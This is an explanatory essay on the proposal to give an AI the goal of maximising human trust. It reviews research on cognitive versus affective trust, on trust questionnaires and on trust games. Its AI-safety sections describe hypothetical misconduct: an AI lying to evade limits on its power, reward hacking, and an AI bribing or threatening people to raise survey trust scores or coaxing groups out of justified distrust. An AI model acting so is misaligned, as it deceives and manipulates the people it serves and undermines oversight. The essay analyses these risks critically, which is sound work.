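# Trust as an objective for AI: cognitive and affective trust, how trust is measured, and what a trust-based reward would require

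## What trust is, and the proposal to make it an AI's goal

A trust-maximizer is a hypothetical AI whose final goal is to have people trust it. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to give AI systems goals they can pursue without harming people. Jan Kirchner, then a doctoral student in computational neuroscience, and Karl von Wendt, a German writer of science-fiction novels and children's books, developed it at AI Safety Camp and published it on the forum LessWrong as "Trust-maximizing AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can handle most of the mental work people do. LessWrong's page *AI Safety Camp* dates the post to 25 February 2022 and describes the camp as a non-profit initiative where researchers collaborate on open problems in reducing existential risk from AI. The post drew a modest 7 points and 26 comments, and some of the most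 useful material is in the comments, where readers pressed Kirchner and von Wendt on what they meant.

They suggested giving an advanced AI the goal to "maximize the total expected trust in it by human adults". "Total" means trust summed over time, or the area under a curve showing how much people trust the system from year to year. "Expected" has its usual statistical meaning, the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

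Kirchner and von Wendt proposed trust as a goal to give an AI a reason not to deceive people. Many alignment researchers think that a capable AI would seek power whatever its final goal, because power helps with almost any goal. People will want to limit that power, but they are fairly easy to fool, so lying to them may be the easiest way around the limits. Trust is slow to build, and one exposed lie can destroy it. That matters little to a scammer, who already has the money by the time the victim finds out, but an AI that wants long-term trust for its own sake has more to lose. They conceded that a good enough liar might never be found out, and they did not claim that an AI with this goal would be safe.

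A commenter asked what trust offers over the more familiar goal of maximising utility, a numerical measure of how good an outcome is. The reply was that trust can signal utility. People tend to trust what benefits them and respects their values, so the AI would have to discover those values to earn trust, and its designers would not have to write them down in advance. This is an attractive feature, but it holds only to the extent that people trust what actually serves them, and the scammer's victim shows that they sometimes don't.

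The post does not define trust or give a way to measure it. Its authors noted only that psychologists distinguish cognitive from affective trust, and that surveys and behaviour often give conflicting results. When another commenter objected that defining trust was the interesting part of the problem, they agreed that they had left out the hard part because they had no solution.

### Trusting, being trustworthy and relying

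Research on trust in psychology and management relies heavily on two definitions from the 1990s. Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the person trusting. This willingness holds whether or not that person can monitor or control the other. Denise Rousseau and colleagues (1998), in *Not So Different After All*, compared how several disciplines use the word and defined it as a psychological state in which someone intends to accept vulnerability because of positive expectations about another's intentions or behaviour. In both definitions, the person has something to lose and accepts that risk because they expect the other party to act well.

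A patient whose surgeon recommends an operation cannot check the diagnosis herself, and she will be unconscious during the surgery. She trusts the surgeon if she is willing to go ahead because she expects him to be competent and to have her interests at heart. Her trust is a state of mind, and it exists before the operation begins.

A surgeon's trustworthiness consists of the qualities that would make a patient's trust in him correct, and he has them or lacks them regardless of what she thinks. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman list three: ability, benevolence (wanting to do right by the person who trusts) and integrity (keeping to principles that person finds acceptable). An excellent surgeon may be trustworthy but have a cold manner and win the trust of few patients, while a whole ward may trust an impostor with a forged diploma and a warm voice.

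Reliance is an action, so the patient can rely on the surgeon by letting him operate without trusting him at all. Suppose that she has appendicitis on a remote island, the only surgeon there seems careless to her, and she will die without the operation. She will consent, and an observer who sees only the signed form cannot tell her apart from a patient with complete confidence in him. Trust can also exist without reliance, since a healthy person may trust her doctor for years without needing him. The clause about monitoring also helps separate the two. A patient who brings in a second surgeon to check every step still relies on the first one, but she needs to trust him very little.

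The proposed goal refers only to the state of mind, so the impostor on the ward would score as well as an honest surgeon whose patients are equally confident. If the designers measured that state of mind by how often people follow the system's advice, they would be measuring reliance instead, and the patient on the island would count as a success.

Trust also usually has a particular object. Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, treats it as a relation among four things: the person who trusts, the party they trust, an action, and a goal that makes the action desirable. A patient trusts a surgeon to remove her appendix so that she recovers, but she may not trust him with her savings. Chen allows that some trust does not fit the scheme, because people sometimes trust a person generally. Still, the scheme helps explain a case raised in the comments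 on the LessWrong post. A commenter pointed out that people often go on supporting a favourite leader after learning that he lied, which seems to undercut the claim that lies destroy trust. von Wendt replied that two kinds of trust are involved. Such followers may not believe what the leader says, but they trust him to advance their interests and would feel betrayed if he turned against those. In Chen's terms, the two kinds of trust involve different actions, so a lie that ruins trust in a leader's word may leave the other trust intact. The proposed goal refers only to "trust in it" and does not specify which kind the AI should seek.

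### Betrayal and disappointment

If trust and reliance can both lead someone to sign the same form, the act alone can't distinguish them. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes them by how we can react to being let down. We can feel betrayed when someone we trust fails us, but only disappointed when something we merely rely on fails. Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose daily habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they relied on his habits without trusting him to keep them. Similarly, a hospital patient can feel betrayed when she learns that her surgeon hid a mistake from her, but only disappointed when the lift gets stuck on the way to the ward.

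Chen explains the difference by distinguishing two ways of expecting something. The patient expects *that* the lift will work, which is a prediction. She also expects honesty *of* her surgeon, which puts a responsibility on him. Unlike a lift, the surgeon has duties, and if he lies, she resents him for failing in one.

Some theories leave this out of the definition and make trust a matter of probability alone. On such a theory, the patient trusts the surgeon if she thinks the probability that he will do the job properly is at least as high as some threshold. If she needs 0.95 before she will risk an operation and she puts his chances at 0.97, she trusts him. This account has the advantage of allowing calculation, and it treats people and machines alike. Critics object to this equal treatment because it implies that she trusts a lift in the same sense that she trusts the surgeon. The theory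 describes something close to what engineers call reliability, the probability that an item performs its required function under given conditions for a stated time.

The trust-maximizer proposal follows the critics in using "trust" in the fuzzy human sense, which has both a rational and an emotional side. Examples are a child's trust in her mother and a driver's trust that other cars will keep to the traffic rules. One reader suggested dropping the nebulous word "trust" and rewarding something like correct predictions, which the reader thought would be vastly harder to game. An AI that correctly predicted the next day's stock market, day after day, would gain credibility with each success. Von Wendt rejected the suggestion because a light switch would be trustworthy in that objective sense.

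Baier's test supports the way he sorts these cases. When a light switch fails, people are annoyed, but they don't think the switch has wronged them. A mother who abandons her child has betrayed the child. The driver is a less intimate case, but someone who narrowly escapes a car running a red light is usually angry at the driver as well as shaken, because people expect each other to stop. The drawback of the choice is that the concept the authors preferred lacks a clear score like the one for the reader's stock market predictor, and they had no substitute to offer.

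The test also has weaknesses, because people's feelings don't always show whether they trusted. People swear at frozen computers, and a very placid patient might not resent her surgeon's lie even though she did trust him. To be useful, the test has to be whether a feeling of betrayal would make sense, which requires deciding what sort of thing can betray someone.

### Whether people can trust a machine

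Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can be a proper object of trust or only of reliance. Chen sets out the sceptical case before arguing against it. One sceptical argument applies the betrayal test. It would be strange to resent a computer for losing a document, so our attitude towards it was not trust. Another argument draws on Edna Ullmann-Margalit's view that to trust someone is first to believe that they have the right intentions towards you, and only secondarily to believe that they are competent. A patient who thinks her surgeon is brilliant but malicious distrusts him. If software has no intentions or goodwill towards anyone, it can deserve confidence at most. A third group of sceptics holds that technology is neutral, so a patient who seems to trust a diagnostic program really trusts the doctor who uses it.

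Chen disagrees, arguing that "mere reliance" was a more plausible description in the 1990s, when information systems were simpler and people could more easily do without them. People now make plans based on what they assume AI systems will do, and they are vulnerable when the systems fail, for instance when a self-driving car malfunctions or a lending algorithm wrongly turns them down. Chen accepts that vulnerability is not enough to support the argument, since we are vulnerable to tornadoes and do not resent them. The argument therefore also relies on derived intentionality. Intentionality is the way a mental state is directed at something, as a belief is *about* the weather. An AI system may derive a form of it from the people who design and use it for their purposes, and Chen thinks this gives us some ground for expecting things of the system as well as predicting what it will do.

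This reply seems incomplete. A chess program may be directed at winning in a borrowed sense, but the sceptics require goodwill towards the person who trusts, and a borrowed aim does not obviously provide that. The sceptics can also answer that borrowed intentions come from the designers, who they already thought were the ones to trust. However, their strongest examples are machines like the malfunctioning computer, and some people might feel betrayed by a system that talks, gives advice and remembers what they told it last week.

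An AI could pursue the proposed goal even if the sceptics are right, because the goal requires only that people trust the AI, and they can do that whether or not their trust is appropriate. But the AI would then be encouraging a mistake, since all the trust it won would be of a kind no machine can deserve, however well it performed.

Chen also discusses an objection that accepts the concept of trust but rejects it as a goal for AI. Judges and parole officers have used algorithms to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and these algorithms have shown bias against certain marginalised groups. Distrust protects people in those groups, so more trust is not always better. An AI whose goal was total trust would always have a reason to talk them out of their distrust.

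### Reward functions, discounting and reward hacking

To give a machine a goal, its designers need something more definite than a sentence. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, they write a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to outcomes. The system then learns to behave in ways that earn as much reward as possible over time. A robot vacuum cleaner might get 1 point for each gram of dust it picks up and lose 5 for each collision with the furniture. If the reward function has no penalty for scaring the cat, training won't discourage the robot from doing it. A trust-maximizer would need a similar rule that takes in the state of the world and returns a number for how much people trust the system.

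Because reward arrives over time, the designers also have to decide how much later reward counts. They do this with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, usually written γ (gamma). The system multiplies the next period's reward by γ, the reward after that by γ², and so on, so that what it maximises is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now and r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards in the periods that follow. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 in the next period is worth 9 today, and the same reward ten periods away is worth about 3.5. With a factor of 0.5 the first is worth 5 and the second about a hundredth of a point. The first system will put up with a good deal now for the sake of later, while the second hardly looks past the next few periods. Kirchner and von Wendt thought that the choice of this number would strongly influence whether honesty or deception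 pays, and they declined to suggest a value.

Reward hacking happens when a system scores highly on the reward as written without achieving what its designers wanted. For example, a game-playing program that loses points when it loses may learn to pause just before defeat and never resume, which avoids the penalty without learning to play the game. The two authors described how this could happen with trust. If the reward came from surveys that ask people whether they trust the AI, the AI could bribe or threaten them into saying yes, much as autocratic governments arrange to win elections.

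## Cognitive and affective trust

Kirchner and von Wendt mentioned two kinds of trust, cognitive and affective. Cognitive trust rests on judgements of another party's competence, reliability and track record, and affective trust on an emotional bond and a sense of being cared for. A patient has cognitive trust in a surgeon if she chooses him because he has done the operation four hundred times with few complications. She may have affective trust in her family doctor of twenty years, whom she tells things she tells nobody else because she feels sure that he cares about her. An AI would have to perform well where people could see it to earn their cognitive trust, and make them feel cared for to earn their affective trust. Researchers disagree about whether these are two distinct kinds of trust, and whether the usual questionnaires can distinguish them.

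### Good reasons and emotional bonds

The standard account of cognitive and affective trust comes from McAllister's *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations* (1995), which combined an idea from sociology with findings from the psychology of close relationships.

The sociological idea goes back to *Trust as a Social Reality* (Lewis and Weigert, 1985), which argued that people choose whom to trust, in which respects and under what circumstances, and base the choice on "good reasons", meaning whatever they take as evidence that the other party deserves it. These reasons fall short of proof, since a patient needs to know something about a surgeon to trust him rationally but would have no need for trust if she knew everything about him. Lewis and Weigert thought that trust also has an emotional foundation in the bond between the people involved.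 A breach of trust provokes outrage and damages the relationship, which is close to Baier's point about betrayal.

Psychologists had meanwhile found a similar distinction in their data. Johnson-George and Swap (1982), in *Measurement of Specific Interpersonal Trust*, developed a questionnaire about trust in a particular person and found that it could measure "reliableness" and "emotional trust" separately. They thought reliableness was more superficial. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985), in *Trust in Close Relationships*, similarly distinguished dependability from faith, by which they meant a feeling of emotional security. Faith takes more time and emotion to build. A man sees his wife as dependable if he is sure she will remember to pay the electricity bill. He has faith in her if he feels secure that she would stand by him through a serious illness, even though neither of them has ever been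 seriously ill.

McAllister thought that colleagues form bonds like this too. Management scholars had tended to assume that at work, feelings matter less than competence, because people are there to get tasks done.

### One trust with several causes

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman treat trust as a single thing caused by beliefs about the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. A patient will be more willing to rely on her surgeon if she thinks he is skilled, means well by her and keeps his word. Whether she goes ahead with the operation also depends on how her trust compares with the risk she sees in it. In this model, her belief that he means well is one reason she trusts him, rather than part of a separate, affective kind of trust.

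Other researchers have matched ability and integrity with cognitive trust and benevolence with affective trust, so the two camps often have the same facts in view. However, their models lead to different predictions, as *A Critical Review of the Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Empirical Literature* (Legood, van der Werff and colleagues, 2022) explains. If trust is a single thing with several causes, the causes can differ only in how strongly they affect it. Once a patient has a given level of trust, her behaviour should not depend on whether skill or kindness produced it. If there are two kinds of trust, each may lead people to do things that the other does not.

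On the one-dimensional view, cognitive and affective sources both add to a single level of trust, so one measurement is enough. On the two-kind view, measuring only the overall level misses the difference between cognitive and affective trust, just as measuring the depth of a bath misses its temperature.

### McAllister's survey of managers

McAllister tested the distinction between cognitive and affective trust on 194 managers and professionals. He started with students and alumni of an executive MBA programme in southern California and asked each participant to bring in two colleagues from other departments. One came from a list of people they worked with best and the other from a list of people they worked with less well, so that the sample would include both strong and weak relationships. This gave him 175 complete pairs of a manager who reported on a colleague and the colleague, who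 answered questions about the same relationship.

The managers rated 11 statements about the colleague from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Six concerned cognitive trust, for example "This person approaches his/her job with professionalism and dedication". The other five concerned affective trust, including one that began "We would both feel a sense of loss if one of us was transferred". Both sets of items were internally consistent, with reliabilities of .91 for cognitive and .89 for affective trust, where 1 would mean that the items in a set measured the same thing without error.

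The two kinds of trust had a correlation of .63, which means they shared about 40 per cent of their variation. Managers who thought a colleague competent usually felt close to that colleague too, but there were plenty of exceptions. To check that he had measured two distinct things, McAllister tested a statistical model that treated them as perfectly correlated, and it fitted the answers significantly worse.

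McAllister also predicted where each kind of trust comes from, and his predictions about affective trust held up well. Managers had more affective trust in colleagues they dealt with often, and in colleagues who said they took a personal interest in the manager and listened to his or her worries. Helping out with a heavy workload had no such effect. McAllister's explanation is that managers treat practical help as a favour to repay, but see a willingness to listen as a sign of care. This result is better evidence than most in the field because the colleagues described their own conduct and the managers reported the trust, so a manager's good mood could not have produced both answers.

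He predicted that managers would have more cognitive trust in colleagues who performed reliably, who shared their ethnic background and who had stronger professional credentials, but he found no significant association with any of the three. The result for reliable performance is surprising because cognitive trust is supposed to consist largely of judgements about reliability. But the measure was weak, because colleagues rated their own reliability and their scores averaged 6.22 out of 7 with little spread, which left little variation to correlate with trust. Supervisors' ratings of the same colleagues did correlate with managers' cognitive trust, at .40. The measure of credentials was also crude, since it only separated people with some postgraduate education from everyone else, in a sample where 84 per cent already had a four-year degree.

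McAllister also expected managers with high cognitive trust to spend less effort on checking up on a colleague and protecting themselves, for instance by keeping a backup plan in case the colleague let them down. He could not test this because he could not statistically distinguish this checking from low cognitive trust. When he forced a perfect correlation between the two, the model fitted the answers just as well as before, so he dropped the checking items from the study.

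The overlap is understandable, because one of the six cognitive items is about whether people who knew more about the colleague would monitor his or her performance more closely. A manager who feels the need to watch a colleague closely is describing a lack of trust. The managers also reported on their own checking, and records of how often they actually looked over a colleague's work might have differed from their answers.

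The survey also has general limits. Almost three-quarters of respondents were highly educated men. Respondents answered only once, so the results fit McAllister's causal account but cannot establish it.

### Trust that outlives its evidence

McAllister thought that affective trust usually needs some cognitive trust to get started, though his survey could not test this. If a new colleague offers to help before anyone knows whether he is dependable, people may suspect that he is trying to ingratiate himself. Once he has a record of doing his job properly, they can more easily see the same offer as kindness.

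As affective trust matures, however, it may stop depending on the other person's record. McAllister took this idea from two sources. The psychologist Robert Zajonc had argued that evaluations are hard to revoke once formed, and that feelings often persist even after the beliefs that first supported them are completely discredited. Holmes and Rempel, in their work on close relationships, had argued that a thought like "this colleague genuinely cares about me" begins as an interpretation of particular things the colleague did. Over time it becomes part of a settled view of the colleague, which people use to interpret new events. They discount transgressions in advance or explain them away, so evidence that would once have counted against the colleague no longer does.

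Suppose a family doctor fails to follow up on a worrying blood test. A new patient would probably think he was careless. A patient who has known him for twenty years may think he must have been overworked that week, or that the laboratory was slow, because she already knows he cares about her. She may be right, but she would have found an excuse for him even if he had been careless, so her trust no longer depends on whether he deserves it.

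The trust-maximizer was proposed because one exposed lie can destroy trust that took years to build. But if people explain away the lies of those they feel close to, a liar loses much less trust when exposed once a bond has formed. This may also explain why some followers stand by a leader after learning that he lied. Von Wendt's explanation was that they never trusted the leader's word, only his commitment to their interests. On McAllister's account, they may have trusted his word as well, and then excused the lie because they were attached to him.

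McAllister's survey cannot show how often this happens, because it used a single questionnaire and so did not track how trust changed after someone was let down. His theory also does not specify how serious a lapse a bond can withstand. A missed blood test is easier to explain away than a forged one, and Lewis and Weigert's remarks on outrage suggest that people can react more fiercely to a betrayal by someone close than to a failure by a stranger. A bond may protect trust after small or ambiguous lapses but worsen the reaction to an undeniable one, though that is a guess.

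### What the affective items measure

McAllister's questionnaire became the standard. Legood and colleagues reviewed 184 studies of cognitive and affective trust and found that 86 per cent used his items or a version of them. They argued that researchers should stop using the questionnaire because it does not measure affective trust.

As part of their case, they asked 31 experts, all with doctorates in organisational behaviour or organisational psychology, to judge whether the wording of each of 64 items from five trust questionnaires expressed a cognitive evaluation, an affective evaluation or something else. For McAllister's cognitive items, 74 per cent of the ratings were cognitive. For his affective items, only 43 per cent were affective, about a quarter were cognitive, and the remaining third were neither.

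The affective items varied in how many experts classified them as affective. Twenty-five of the 31 experts agreed that the item about a sense of loss was affective. Only three said the same about being able to talk freely to a colleague about difficulties at work, and most thought that item was neither affective nor cognitive. The experts split three ways over whether the colleague would respond constructively and caringly to one's problems, with slightly more choosing "cognitive" than either other option. This makes sense because a person can expect such a response without any particular feeling, much as one might expect a good receptionist to be polite.

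Small changes in an item's wording could affect how experts classify it more than its content does. One of the other questionnaires begins some items with "I think that this individual" and others with "I feel that this individual". Twenty-eight experts classed an "I think" item about not being misled as cognitive, and 17 classed an "I feel" item about honest negotiation as affective. But people often say "I feel that" when they mean "I believe that", so the affective rating may reflect only the choice of verb. Anyone who adapted such items to measure trust in an AI would have the same problem.

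From this, Legood and colleagues concluded that both halves of McAllister's questionnaire mostly record beliefs. The cognitive items concern the colleague, such as whether he is competent and well prepared, and the affective items mainly concern the relationship with him, such as whether the two can share their problems. In psychology, affect usually means emotions and moods, which the questionnaire hardly covers. Legood and colleagues trace the problem to a change McAllister made to the idea he borrowed from Lewis and Weigert. Lewis and Weigert counted the expectation that someone will be kind to you as one of the "good reasons" for trust, which made it cognitive, but McAllister moved it to the affective side.

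This result is surprising because McAllister had also consulted experts. He had 11 scholars sort 48 possible items into cognitive, affective, both or neither, and kept only the items they found unambiguous. The two groups most likely disagreed because they worked from different definitions. McAllister's scholars had his definition of affective trust, which is about mutual care and concern, and an item about responding caringly fits that well. Legood and colleagues gave their experts definitions from research on attitudes, in which "affective" means something closer to "felt". The low figure of 43 per cent shows that the items are a poor match for affect in that sense, but they may still measure a bond of mutual care.

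Whether McAllister's questionnaire measures affective trust well depends on what "affective" means. Legood and colleagues define affect-based trust as trust that comes from emotion or mood, including moods that have nothing to do with the other person. This includes the extra trust a manager has in a colleague on a sunny morning because the weather has cheered her up. Experiments have found that such moods do influence trust, and McAllister's items cannot detect this. But the manager's extra trust may fade within hours, so it seems different in kind from a patient's trust in her doctor of twenty years. The word "affective" seems to cover both a lasting bond, which is likely to involve beliefs as well as feelings, and a passing emotional state that can raise or lower trust. A critic can reasonably complain that researchers measured the bond through beliefs about it, but asking about moods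 instead would measure something else.

### How far the two kinds overlap

The other argument against the distinction is that measures of the two kinds of trust are strongly correlated. Legood and colleagues combined the results of 106 studies that measured both. For trust in a leader, the correlation between cognitive and affective trust was .77, based on 61 studies and almost 15,000 people. For trust in teammates and co-workers, it was .69. Both figures are corrected for measurement error, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. Without the correction, they were .67 and .59, close to McAllister's original .63.

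Correlations of this size make it hard to separate the effects of cognitive and affective trust, because few people have much of one and little of the other. They do not prove that the two are the same, since height and weight are also correlated but are different quantities. A better test is whether the two kinds of trust go with different outcomes, as we would expect if they are distinct. Some individual studies linked only affective trust to job performance, while others linked only cognitive trust. The table gives the averages that Legood and colleagues found for several outcomes, again corrected for measurement error.

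| Outcome | Correlation with affective trust | Correlation with cognitive trust |
|---|---|---|
| Doing one's own job well (trust in leader) | .25 | .22 |
| Helping beyond one's job (trust in leader) | .39 | .27 |
| Job satisfaction (trust in leader) | .44 | .41 |
| Commitment to the organisation (trust in leader) | .56 | .47 |
| Sharing knowledge (trust in co-workers or team) | .52 | .44 |
| Team performance | .41 | .52 |

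They reported no significant difference between the two columns for any outcome they studied, and concluded that the two kinds of trust are too similar to treat as distinct. They prefer to think of trust as one thing with cognitive and affective causes, as Mayer, Davis and Schoorman do, although they think the list of causes should be much longer than ability, benevolence and integrity. They would also expect this overlap if the questionnaire measures beliefs about a person and beliefs about the relationship with that person. The person is half of the relationship, and you can learn something about the person from how the relationship is going.

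The conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence for it. Legood and colleagues judged significance by whether the 95 per cent confidence intervals of the two correlations overlapped. Two such intervals can overlap slightly even when a direct test would find the difference significant, and for helping beyond one's job they only just overlap. The differences also run roughly in the direction one would expect if there are two kinds of trust. Affective trust correlates somewhat more strongly with helping people and sharing knowledge with them, and cognitive trust with team performance. This doesn't show that the differences are real, but it makes them more plausible than "no significant difference" might suggest.

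Legood and colleagues recommend starting again, with more attention to how emotions affect trust, because the two halves of the questionnaire would overlap just as much if they were relabelled person-based and relationship-based trust. Affective trust may even form first, since people often react emotionally to someone before they have much evidence about them, though McAllister and others assumed it takes longer to develop. Most of the few studies that looked at the order found that cognitive trust predicts later affective trust. In one experiment with MBA students, however, affective trust formed quickly during a simulated negotiation and influenced how they saw the rest of it, while cognitive trust grew gradually.

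### Evidence for two kinds

The review also contains evidence for the distinction. A few of the studies compared statistical models with one and two trust factors, and the two-factor model usually fitted the answers better, both for trust in leaders and for trust in professional contacts. Webber (2008) found that a single factor best described trust among teammates three weeks after they started working together, but that two factors described it best by five weeks. A natural reading is that new teammates have only a general impression of each other, and that affective trust separates from it once they have had the chance to do each other personal kindnesses.

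Legood and colleagues reply that finding two factors shows only that the items measure two things, not that one is cognitive and the other affective. This is fair, since beliefs about a colleague and beliefs about the relationship would also produce two factors. But if those beliefs are separate enough to do so, anyone measuring how much a person trusts a colleague may still need to ask about both.

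Some results suggest that cognitive and affective trust can have opposite effects. When McAllister included both in a model of how much managers helped a colleague, affective trust was associated with more help and cognitive trust with less. He suggested that a manager may see little reason to help someone who seems perfectly capable. However, cognitive trust taken alone was associated with slightly *more* help, and this association reversed only when the model accounted for affective trust. Such reversals can occur when two influences are highly correlated. McAllister called the finding exploratory and wanted further work to show that it was not unique to his sample.

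*Do I Contribute More When I Trust More?* (Ng and Chua, 2006) reports a comparable pattern in a public-goods experiment, where people decide how much to put into a common pot that benefits the whole group. Affective trust raised contributions, while high cognitive trust could lower them. A possible reason is that someone who is confident that others will contribute can keep her own money and still benefit. These opposing effects suggest that cognitive and affective trust are distinct.

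The most direct evidence comes from Gill, Vreeker-Williamson and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Cognition-based and Affect-based Trust Attitudes on Trust Intentions*. They noted that standard definitions of trust combine a positive expectation of the other party, which they called a trust attitude, with a willingness to be vulnerable to that party, which they called a trust intention. McAllister's questionnaire measures attitudes, and they tested whether cognitive and affective attitudes lead to different intentions. They studied two intentions, reliance (willingness to depend on a colleague's skills) and disclosure (willingness to tell the colleague something sensitive).

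They created the two attitudes separately, which avoids the problem that people rarely have one without the other. In their first experiment, 224 students read about a fictional junior consultant called Peter. In some versions Peter had good grades and finished his work on time, and in others he had poor grades and was often late. Independently of this, the students read either that they liked Peter and he really listened, or that they did not like him and he did not listen. The students then said what they would do in ten work situations. In one, they had to miss a meeting and could let Peter give their presentation. In another, problems with their partner at home were affecting their work and they could tell Peter about it.

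Competence and warmth each made the students more willing to rely on Peter, to about the same degree. Warmth also made them much more willing to confide in him, but competence had no significant effect on disclosure. A capable but cold Peter and a likeable but unreliable one scored about the same on reliance, averaging 5.56 and 5.30 out of 9, while the likeable Peter scored higher on disclosure, at 5.80 compared with 4.12. A second experiment with a different fictional colleague produced much the same pattern, except that competence had a small effect on disclosure.

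This is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the amount of trust matters, not its source. If the two versions of Peter produced the same amount of trust, as the reliance scores suggest, the students should have been equally willing to confide in them. A defender of the one-dimensional view could reply that the two intentions concern different actions. In Chen's terms, trusting Peter to give a good presentation and trusting him to respond kindly to bad news are different relations. A single kind of trust could be high for one action and low for the other, with ability mattering more for presentations and benevolence for confidences. The experiments do not rule this out, but if the reply is right, one number cannot describe how much the students trusted Peter overall.

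The disclosure result is also partly circular. McAllister's affective items include being able to talk freely about difficulties at work, and participants in the disclosure situations were asked whether they would do that, so a strong link between the two is unsurprising. In all the experiments, people reported what they would do in an imagined situation, which may differ from what they would do with an actual secret at stake.

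### Feeling safe with someone careless

The distinction matters most when a person has one kind of trust without the other. Suppose a woman has a colleague who loses files and forgets deadlines but would drop everything to help her if she were in trouble. She knows he is careless, yet she feels safe with him, and he was the first person at work she told when she became ill.

For their third experiment, Gill and colleagues asked full-time workers to write about real colleagues instead of the fictional Peter, who may have been too thin a character to inspire real trust. This time, people were more willing to rely on a competent but distant colleague than on a caring one who made careless mistakes, with average scores of 3.64 and 2.70 out of 5. Warmth no longer made up for incompetence when they pictured a particular person giving their presentation. They were still far more willing to confide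 in the caring colleague, with average scores of 3.47 against 2.13. Among these workers, ratings of cognitive and affective trust had a correlation of .60, almost as high as McAllister's. So the two kinds of trust usually go together in real working relationships, but when a colleague inspires only one, people treat that colleague quite differently depending on which it is.

Researchers on both sides could predict that the woman will tell her colleague about her illness but will not let him book her flights. They disagree about how to describe her trust in him. McAllister would say that her affective trust is high and her cognitive trust is low. A theorist who treats trust as one-dimensional could say that she is willing to be vulnerable to him in some matters but not in others. Legood and colleagues might add that her conviction that he cares about her is a belief, and that only the ease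 she feels in his company is affect.

Averaging cognitive and affective trust into one score can hide a disagreement between them. Someone who gave a colleague the top mark of 7 on each of McAllister's five affective items and a 2 on each of the six cognitive ones would average about 4.3 over all eleven. Someone with no strong opinion about a colleague, who marked the middle of the scale throughout, would average 4. An AI rewarded for that average would receive nearly the same reward in both cases, so its designers would have to decide how much each kind of trust should count.

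The case also shows that a bond does not always stop people from noticing faults. The woman has noticed the lost files, and they have not changed how she feels about him. On McAllister's account of mature affective trust, we might expect her to have stopped noticing them or to have an excuse ready for each one. But she may not have thought through what his carelessness means for her secret. She feels safe because she is sure he would never hurt her on purpose, but a man who loses files could still leave a letter about her illness in the office printer.

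## Why surveys and behaviour disagree about trust between people

Most of the evidence on cognitive and affective trust comes from questionnaires, and even the experiments with the fictional Peter recorded only what people said they would do. Economists have compared people's answers about trust with what they do when they can lose money, and the two often disagree. In one well-known experiment, the standard survey question was a better predictor of how fairly people treated others than of whether they trusted them. Anyone who wants to turn trust into a number needs to know whether surveys and experiments disagree because they measure trust poorly or because they measure different things.

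### The general trust question and the trust game

The most widely used survey measure is the general trust question: "Generally speaking, would you say that most people can be trusted or that you ..." The General Social Survey, which has interviewed samples of Americans since 1972, uses this wording. The World Values Survey, which covers many countries, has nearly the same question, but its cautious answer is that one needs to be very careful. About 40 per cent of Americans chose the trusting answer between 1972 and 1996. The figure was 44 per cent among white respondents and 16 per cent among Black respondents.

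Economists have drawn large conclusions from these answers. Stephen Knack and Philip Keefer, for example, found in 1997 that an increase of one standard deviation in a country's trust predicted an increase of more than half a standard deviation in its economic growth. If the question measured something other than trust, such as the respondents' own honesty, a finding like this would need a different explanation.

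The usual behavioural measure is the trust game, which Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced in 1995. Two anonymous players each start with some money. The sender decides how much of hers to pass to the receiver, and the experimenter triples whatever she sends. The receiver then decides how much to return. Economists usually treat the amount sent as a measure of trust and the share returned as a measure of trustworthiness.

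Suppose the sender starts with 10 and sends 5. The experimenter triples this, so the receiver gets 15. If the receiver returns 6, the sender ends with 10 − 5 + 6 = 11 and the receiver gains 9. Both are better off than if the sender had kept all 10. But the receiver could have returned nothing, which would have left the sender with 5 and no way to get the rest back.

If both players cared only about their own money, the receiver would return nothing, and a sender who foresaw this would send nothing. In practice, senders typically pass on about half of their money, and receivers return a little more than a third of what they receive. When the experimenter triples the transfer, the sender breaks even if the receiver returns a third, so senders gain only slightly on average by trusting a stranger.

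These averages depend on how experimenters run the game. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) combined 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Senders' transfers varied with whether payment was random and whether the other player was simulated, and receivers' behaviour varied with how much the experimenter multiplied the transfer. *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier analysis of 84 games by Johnson and Mislin, attributed about 40 per cent of the variation in trust and 30 per cent of the variation in trustworthiness to differences in procedure. Two laboratories can therefore find different levels of trust in similar people, so comparing amounts sent across studies is risky.

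### What Harvard students did with fifteen dollars

Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues (2000) made the first systematic comparison of the two measures in *Measuring Trust*. They gave a long questionnaire to 258 Harvard undergraduates, 196 of whom played two games three to four weeks later. Partners in the trust game met and listed the friends they had in common before the experimenters separated them. Each sender received $15. The experimenters only doubled the amount sent, because they worried that tripling it would lead nearly everyone to send everything.

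Students who had said that most people can be trusted sent 22 cents more than those who had chosen the cautious answer. The standard error was $1.02, so the difference was not statistically significant. Two longer questionnaires from psychology, with 12 and 25 questions, predicted the amount sent no better. Of the twelve measures of trusting attitudes that Glaeser and colleagues tried, ten had no significant relationship with the amount sent.

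Questions about past behaviour were more informative. The questionnaire asked how often students lent money to friends, lent them possessions and left their door unlocked when nobody was home. An index of these three habits correlated at .22 with the amount sent. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on it sent about 86 cents more.

The general trust question did predict how much receivers returned. Those who had said that most people can be trusted returned a share about 11 percentage points larger than other receivers did. When Glaeser and colleagues combined the question with two others, about whether people are fair and whether they are helpful, the resulting index correlated at .34 with the share returned. Asking students directly whether they were trustworthy did not help predict the share. Those who rated themselves more highly returned slightly less, but the difference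 was not significant. Glaeser and colleagues concluded that the best way to find out whether someone is trustworthy is to ask whether they trust others.

They suggested an explanation based on the false consensus effect, people's tendency to overestimate how similar others are to them. A student asked whether most people can be trusted would use her own conduct as evidence. If she would return the money, she would assume that others would too.

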